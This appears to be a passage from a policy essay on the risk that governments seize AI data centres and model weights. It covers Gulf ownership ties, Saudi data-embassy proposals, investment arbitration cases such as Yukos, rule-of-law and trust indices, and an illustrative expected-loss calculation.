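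The state also needs researchers to stay and work hard. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports in early 2025. Travel restrictions address jhallard's point that researchers can leave, but a researcher who cannot emigrate can still resign or put in less effort. DeepSeek and several of its Chinese competitors publish the weights of leading models. The Chinese state can already download these, so it would gain more from DeepSeek's unreleased work and engineers than from the published weights.

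### The Gulf states as owners

Gulf states already own, or have close ties to, many of the companies that build AI data centres in the region. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs Abu Dhabi's G42. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The kingdom's more than 60 data centres had a combined capacity of about 440 megawatts in 2025, up from 68 megawatts in 2021, according to *Saudi Arabia's data center race* (Diaaeddine, 2026).

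A ruler who wanted one of these buildings would not have to seize it from a private owner. American companies would mainly risk losing their model weights, any chips they own and their right to use the site. Saudi Arabia's detailed expropriation statute covers land and buildings, so seizing foreign software would probably rest on a special decree.

Saudi Arabia has bargained with foreign owners before. It bought out the American shareholders of the oil company Aramco in stages, taking 25% in 1973, 60% in 1974 and the rest by 1980, and the Americans kept providing technical help. It treated its own citizens more harshly in November 2017, when it detained hundreds of princes and businessmen over alleged corruption, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. Officials later said the detainees had given up more than $100 billion in cash, property and shares. The state acquired 60% of the broadcaster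 MBC, whose chairman had been detained. Most of the detainees signed settlements, so no court decided whether the state was entitled to their property.

American control over chip exports gives foreign companies in the Gulf some protection against seizure. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A Gulf government that seized an American company's servers would keep the chips inside them, but the US government could refuse licences for more, much as China stopped exports from Nexperia's factory. The seized chips would age, and the Gulf government would have trouble getting replacements and technical support.

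That threat works best while the Gulf still needs American chips, and it protects the company only if Washington wants to use it. It also doesn't protect data centres from other states. After the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, retaliatory drones and missiles damaged several Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* (2026).

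### Data embassies

Saudi Arabia has proposed a law that would reduce its own power over some servers by allowing data embassies, which store information in one country under another country's law. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reports that Estonia and Monaco already have data embassies in Luxembourg. Governments invented them for their own records, but companies now want them to avoid rules that keep data within a country's borders, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*.

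Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) compares the three kinds of hub in the Saudi draft, which was published in April 2025. A private hub would serve only a foreign government, under that government's law. In an extended hub, a company could serve itself or its customers under the foreign state's law. Both would need a treaty between the two states. A virtual hub would need only Saudi approval of the foreign state, and a Saudi provider would run it for customers based in that state.

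If an American developer stored its weights in a virtual hub and Saudi Arabia had approved the United States, the weights would count as "customer content" and American courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over them. The servers would still belong to the Saudi provider. Saudi authorities could act if they reasonably thought that hosting or processing the content might harm the kingdom or another state, as Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* explains. A model that could help with cyberattacks might easily raise that concern.

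The Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty. The hub's legal protection would then normally continue for 120 days so that customers could move their data. A developer could use that time to copy its weights elsewhere and delete the Saudi copy. By comparison, Anthropic had only hours to respond to the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But the draft also provides that nothing in it may prejudice Saudi national security, and officials in a hurry could argue that they therefore need not wait 120 days.

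Semafor reported that Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law by January 2026, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still lists it as a draft. Analysts told Computer Weekly in 2025 that embassy status might help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips, but Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of them before any such law existed.

G42 is offering a similar service from Abu Dhabi under agreements in which governments settle jurisdiction in advance, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI*. In January 2026 the leaders of India and the UAE told officials to explore digital embassies under "mutually recognised sovereignty arrangements", New Kerala reported.

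Even with legal immunity, a foreign company would not control the site, because the host country would still supply the electricity and network links. Encryption would give more protection against copying. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* lists confidential computing among the terms customers should negotiate. This technique keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so whoever runs the building cannot easily read it. If the developer held the keys abroad, a state that seized the machines might get hardware without a usable model.

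A data embassy can also give another government more power over a company. An American developer that put its Saudi servers under American law would give Washington more legal power over them. The CLOUD Act of 2018 already lets American authorities demand data from American providers wherever they store it. *بياناتك ليست بعيدة عن يد واشنطن.. حتى لو مخزنة خارج أمريكا* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes a US diplomatic push against governments that want to shield their data from American law.

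### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he immediately softened this, saying companies could still build abroad but would pay "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise take all the data centres, and said his administration would stop a planned one in Finland. He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026).

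After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February, the president would probably need Congress to approve a new tax. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, so a bill might be hard to pass after January. Export controls would be easier to use, because the Commerce Department can already refuse licences for the chips that many foreign data centres need.

In the Gulf, Trump's threat to tax American companies that build abroad adds political risk to $153 billion of planned data centres, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026). The tax might not cover a site like Stargate UAE, because the Emirati company G42 is building it. Officials would have to decide whether renting a foreign company's data centre counts as building one.

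The proposal would not take anyone's property, but it would affect which governments could later seize which assets. If a developer kept all its servers in the United States, the American government could requisition all of them, but the Saudi and Indian governments could not.

### What a foreign owner can do after a seizure

An investment treaty lets an investor from one country bring a claim against the other country's government before independent arbitrators, usually three lawyers. Most treaties allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination, by a fair procedure and with prompt compensation at market value. They often protect know-how and intellectual property as well as buildings, so a developer could bring a claim if it could prove that the state had copied its model weights.

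The United States has no such treaty in force with India, China, Saudi Arabia or the UAE. To be protected, an American developer would have to invest through a subsidiary in a country that has one, before it could foresee a dispute. Britain, for example, has a treaty with the UAE. In 2015 arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim against Australia's plain cigarette packaging because the company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary to gain treaty protection when it could already foresee the dispute. India ended most of its older treaties from 2016 onwards. Under its 2024 treaty with the UAE, investors must spend three years in local courts before they can start arbitration.

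Governments can also invoke national security. In 2011 India cancelled a contract giving the company Devas use of satellite capacity, saying the armed forces needed the radio frequencies. Devas's Mauritian investors went to arbitration. In 2016 a majority of the arbitrators found that India's security interests covered 60% of the frequencies, so India owed compensation only for the other 40%. A state that seized an AI model for its army would argue that its security interests covered the whole model and that it therefore owed no compensation.

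A developer can also put an arbitration clause in its contract with G42 or Humain, which avoids the need for a treaty. The developer would then have a claim against the company that signed, but not necessarily against the state behind that company.

An investor that wins an arbitration case against a state may still not be paid. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, but they generally protect embassies, military property and central bank reserves. The investor has to find commercial property that belongs to the state itself. Gulf sovereign wealth funds have large holdings abroad, but a fund can argue that it is legally separate from its government.

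This pressure sometimes works. In December 2020 arbitrators ordered India to pay the British company Cairn Energy $1.2 billion plus interest and costs over a retrospective tax. In July 2021 Cairn got a French court to freeze about 20 Indian government properties in Paris. India repealed the tax the following month and had refunded about $1.06 billion by February 2022. Cairn gave up its claim to interest and costs.

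### Twenty years of Yukos

Yukos shareholders have had a much harder time collecting from Russia. Yukos was Russia's largest oil company when police arrested its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in October 2003. The authorities then claimed more than $20 billion in taxes and penalties. In December 2004 they auctioned its main production unit for about $9.4 billion to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos was bankrupt by August 2006, and Rosneft acquired most of what remained.

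Three companies that held most of Yukos's shares began arbitration against Russia in February 2005 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which Russia had signed but never ratified. In July 2014 the arbitrators ruled that Russia had used the tax claims to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. They put the shareholders' loss at $66.7 billion but awarded about $50 billion, deducting 25% because Yukos had abused tax breaks in low-tax regions. An AI developer that had broken the host country's data or export rules could lose part of its award in the same way.

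The European Court of Human Rights awarded Yukos's shareholders a further €1.87 billion that month. It had found that Russia imposed unlawful penalties and was disproportionately harsh in collecting tax, but not that Russia planned to destroy the company. Russia has not paid either award.

Russia asked courts in the Netherlands, where the arbitration had taken place, to cancel the $50 billion award. A district court did so in 2016 because it thought the treaty did not bind Russia to arbitrate. An appeals court restored the award in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. By then, interest had raised the debt to more than $65 billion, and the shareholders were still looking for Russian property that foreign courts would let them take.

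If a government seized an AI developer's servers and weights early in 2027 and the case took as long, the arbitrators would rule in mid-2036 and the last challenge would fail in late 2047. The owner might then receive the weights' value on the day of the seizure, with interest. By jhallard's estimate, the model would have fallen behind its best competitors by the spring of 2027.

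## Does institutional trust explain the differences?

An investor who might wait 20 years for compensation wants to know which governments are likely to seize its property. Public trust in a country's institutions is an imperfect guide, because people can trust a government that nobody can restrain, or distrust one even though it regularly loses in court.

### Trusted governments and restrained governments

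The public relations firm Edelman (2026) publishes an index that averages people's trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. The World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) scores countries from 0 to 1 on how well the rule of law works in practice, using surveys of the public and of legal experts.

| Country | Edelman trust index, 2026 | World Justice Project score, 2025 | Rank among 143 |
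|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80 | 0.48 | 92 |
| United Arab Emirates | 80 | 0.64 | 37 |
| India | 74 | 0.49 | 86 |
| Netherlands | 58 | 0.82 | 9 |
| United States | 47 | 0.68 | 27 |
| Germany | 44 | 0.83 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 44 | 0.78 | 14 |

The three countries with the most trust have the three lowest scores for the rule of law. Germany has the highest rule-of-law score but ties with Britain for the lowest trust. Only the Netherlands does fairly well on both.

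Edelman's index is a rough measure of trust in the state because it also counts trust in companies and newspapers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks about the national government separately. In its 2023 survey, 44% of Dutch people, 36% of Germans and 27% of Britons had high or moderately high trust in their national government. The other four countries did not take part. The Pew Research Center found in September 2025 that 17% of US adults trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. The figure was 26% among Republicans and 9% among Democrats, so the answers depend heavily on who is president.

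The overall rule of law score is also too broad, since it includes crime control, which is of little use to an investor assessing the risk of expropriation. Two of its components are more relevant. The first, constraints on government powers, covers limits set by legislatures, courts, auditors and the press, punishment for official misconduct, and lawful transfers of power. The second measures whether the government avoids illegal seizures and pays adequately for legal ones.

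The World Justice Project (2025) ranked the United States 36th on constraints, nine places below its overall rank. The American score fell from 0.81 in 2016 to 0.63 in 2025, according to Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds*. Other organisations report a similar trend. V-Dem's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (2026) calls the American decline "unprecedented", and International IDEA's *Global Democracy Report* (2026) puts the country at 50-year lows. Yet Edelman's trust figure for the United States was 47 in both 2025 and 2026.

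Britain may have fallen in the rankings too. LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026) puts it 18th in the 2026 index, subject to confirmation, but with an unchanged score of 0.78. The lower rank should therefore matter little to a developer with servers in London.

### Why trust in China is hard to measure

People in China may worry about who will see their answers if they tell a survey researcher that they distrust the government. Researchers can reduce this fear with a list experiment. They show half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same question, but their list also includes a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Communist Party. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but no respondent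 has had to say whether they do.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly, but estimated support in the list experiments was between 50% and 70%. The true figure may be even lower, since some people probably distrusted the list too.

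Fear does not always distort answers this much. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments in Russia in 2015 and concluded that most of Vladimir Putin's high approval was genuine. People in China may also have good reasons to trust their government after decades of rising incomes. But censorship makes the government's failures harder to learn about, so even a sincere answer may rest on selective information.

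The UAE's results are also harder to interpret because roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners whose right to stay depends on the state. Edelman interviews people online, which tends to leave out poorer and rural people in countries like India. The gap between China's 80 and Germany's 44 therefore reflects differences in who answers and what they feel able to say, as well as real differences in opinion.

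### Promises a ruler cannot easily break

Investors care more about whether a government will keep its promises once it has their money than about whether the public likes it. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast explained how legal limits can make a ruler's promises more believable. They studied seventeenth-century England, where kings forced rich subjects to lend them money and repaid it late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his bankers.

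After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes and could no longer easily dismiss judges. Many members of Parliament came from the class that lent to the government, so they had reason to block a default. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. The state paid 14% interest on a long-term loan in 1693 but 3% by 1739. On this account, the Crown could borrow more because it could no longer break its promises to lenders.

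Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh challenged the timing in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006). They found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved with wars. Lenders may have needed to see the new institutions survive several crises before trusting them. Investors might take just as long to rely on a Gulf government's law protecting foreign servers, especially if its ministers could suspend the law.

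*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon, describes how a government's incentives change after an investor arrives, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can demand low taxes before it builds because it could go to another country. Once the mine is working, the company cannot take it away, local staff have learned to run it, and the government no longer has to worry that the project will fail. The government can then raise taxes, demand shares or take the mine.

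Chile's copper industry followed this course. American companies built the large mines, and in the late 1960s the government bought majority stakes in several of them. In July 1971 Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the mines. President Salvador Allende then deducted what he called excess profits from the compensation, so the owners of the biggest mines received nothing until a later government settled with them.

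A data centre has some of the same weaknesses, since nobody can move the building or its power lines. But most of the money goes into chips that the host would need a foreign supplier to replace. Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that the obsolescing bargain described mining better than technology-intensive manufacturing, where host countries still needed the foreign company's new products. If the Gulf states could buy Chinese chips as good as the American ones they now depend on, an American company's bargaining position there would become more like a copper mining company's.

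### Which governments expropriate

Witold Henisz built an index to measure the kind of limits that North and Weingast described. It counts the bodies that can block a change of policy, such as a second chamber or an independent court, and adjusts for whether the same party controls them. Each extra body raises the score by less than the one before. By this logic, the American president faces stronger limits when his opponents hold Congress, as they will from January 2027, even though the constitution stays the same.

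In *The Institutional Environment for Multinational Investment* (2000), Henisz compared 3,389 foreign manufacturing operations belonging to 461 companies in 112 countries. Where political limits on the government were weak, companies were more likely to share ownership with a local partner, who might have influence with the government. Sharing ownership was less attractive when the partner could turn that influence against them. The study is evidence of what companies feared, but not of how often governments took their property.

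In *Political Risk, Democratic Institutions, and Foreign Direct Investment* (2008), Nathan Jensen used the prices and ratings of political risk insurers and found that coverage against expropriation was cheaper in democracies, with stronger limits on the executive accounting for much of the difference. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a government, so their prices should be better informed than an opinion poll, but they may still share prejudices about which countries are safe.

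Quan Li's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investment* (2009) provides a more direct test by studying actual seizures in 63 developing countries between 1960 and 1990. Li argued that a leader needs both a reason to expropriate and the ability to do it. A leader who expects to lose office soon may take the assets now because he has less to lose by scaring off investors than one who expects to stay for decades. Li found that seizures were more common where leaders faced weaker limits.

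Courts seem to matter independently of elections. In a survey by Glen Biglaiser and Joseph Staats, executives of American companies operating in Latin America ranked effective courts and property protection above democracy. Legislatures can also help, even in some dictatorships. In *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk* (2017), Matthew Wilson and Joseph Wright found that legislatures were associated with lower expropriation risk where a party or the army ruled, but not where one man ruled. A Chinese legislature that shared power with a collective leadership might therefore have reassured investors more than one that Xi Jinping dominates.

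These studies may miss the risk in the most dangerous countries, where there may be few seizures because companies stay away and leave little to take. Expropriations in developing countries peaked in the mid-1970s and had almost stopped ten years later, which is hard to explain by institutions because courts and constitutions changed much more slowly. By the mid-1980s, the wave of oil and mining takeovers was largely over, and indebted governments badly needed foreign money. Chile had also been a democracy for decades when its Congress voted to take the mines.

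Nearly all this research concerns foreign companies in poorer countries. The American government's dispute with Anthropic concerned a domestic company, which cannot threaten to withdraw to its home country or ask another government for help. The results support the general idea that seizure is less likely when someone can block the leader, but we cannot use them to estimate the chance that Washington will take over an AI developer.

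### A $10 billion data centre over five years

Suppose a company invests $10 billion in a data centre and considers the risk of seizure over five years. Its expected loss is the site's value multiplied by the chance of seizure in that period and the share of the value it would not recover. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured these risks for AI data centres.

If the annual chance of seizure in a country with strong limits is 1%, the chance of escaping seizure for five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance of losing the site. If compensation covers 90% of the site's value, the company would lose the remaining $1 billion in a seizure, so its expected loss over five years is about $49 million.

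If weak limits mean a 5% yearly chance of seizure and the company recovers 20% of the value, the chance of a seizure within five years rises to about 22.6%. The company would lose $8 billion in a seizure, so its expected loss is about $1.8 billion, or 37 times as much.

| Chance of seizure each year | Share recovered | Expected loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | $49 million |
| 5% | 90% | $226 million |
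| 1% | 20% | $392 million |
| 5% | 20% | $1.8 billion |

With these numbers, poor compensation does more damage than a higher chance of seizure. A government that wants investment could therefore gain a lot by promising to pay and making the promise enforceable abroad, even if it kept the power to seize.

The calculation assumes the site stays worth $10 billion. If its value fell by $2 billion a year as the chips aged, the expected loss in the riskier country would drop to about $1.1 billion. The calculation also leaves out delay, and 20% recovered after two decades in court is worth far less than 20% paid at once.

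An investor would want a higher return to cover the risk. In the safer country, the yearly expected loss is about 0.1% of the investment (1% × 10%), which hardly matters. In the riskier one, it is 4% (5% × 80%), or $400 million in the first year. Cheap electricity or a tax holiday might offset that loss, which may help explain why companies still build in countries with weak courts.

### Emergency powers in the pandemic

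Public trust could also affect seizure if voters who trust their government are more willing to let it use emergency powers. Researchers were able to study this in many countries at once during the Covid-19 pandemic.

In *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (2020), Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov used mobile phone location data to compare European regions. They found that after governments imposed lockdowns in March 2020, people in regions with more political trust cut their non-essential trips more sharply.

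But trusted governments did not necessarily give stricter orders. Dimiter Toshkov, Brendan Carroll and Kutsal Yesilkagit found that in the first wave of Covid-19, European countries with less social trust and less effective governments tended to close schools and impose lockdowns sooner. Officials who expect people to cooperate can start by asking, as Sweden's largely did. Similarly, a government that AI companies trusted might get access to a model by agreement, while a distrusted one might have to threaten the companies first.

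Emergency measures can also affect trust in government. Damien Bol and colleagues were surveying people in 15 western European countries when the lockdowns began, so they could compare those who answered just before with those who answered just after. Lockdowns slightly raised trust in the government and support for the party in power. A president who seized an AI system during a visible emergency might see a similar rise, at least for a while, and cite it as public approval.

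The effect of distrust is harder to predict because it depends on whom people distrust. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that people in low-trust countries wanted more government regulation, even where they thought the government was corrupt. They trusted businesses even less. Americans who distrust both Washington and the AI companies might therefore support a takeover if they feared the companies more.

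Distrust of government also does not reliably make people want a strong leader. In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked about a system in which a leader can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. About 67% of Indians thought it would be a good way to govern, compared with 37% of Britons, 26% of Americans and 16% of Germans. Germany and Britain have the same score on Edelman's trust index, but Britons were more than twice as likely to favour such a leader. In India, both trust and support for such a leader are high. History may explain more of these differences than trust does, since Germans learn at school what happened when their parliament gave Hitler emergency powers in 1933.

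Researchers disagree about how Americans react to a president who acts alone. Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski argue in *No Blank Check* (2022) that many voters dislike unilateral action even when they support the policy. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner found in 2017 that people mostly judged such actions by their party and by whether they liked the result. If Christenson and Kriner are right, a president's own supporters would probably accept a seizure, and low trust nationwide would give a developer little protection.

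Existing limits did make a difference during the pandemic. Sarah Engler and colleagues compared 34 European countries in *Democracy in Times of the Pandemic* (2021) and found that governments were more reluctant to restrict people's freedom where democratic principles were strongly protected. The study compared the countries at one point in time, so other differences between them may have contributed. It also concerned limits on citizens' movements, which affect far more voters than taking over one company would.

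On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament voted 137 to 53 to let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree with no fixed end date. Less than three weeks later, his government used a decree to take control of Kartonpack, a publicly traded maker of cardboard packaging. Orbán's party already held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, so he did not need unusually trusting voters to get the power to rule by decree.
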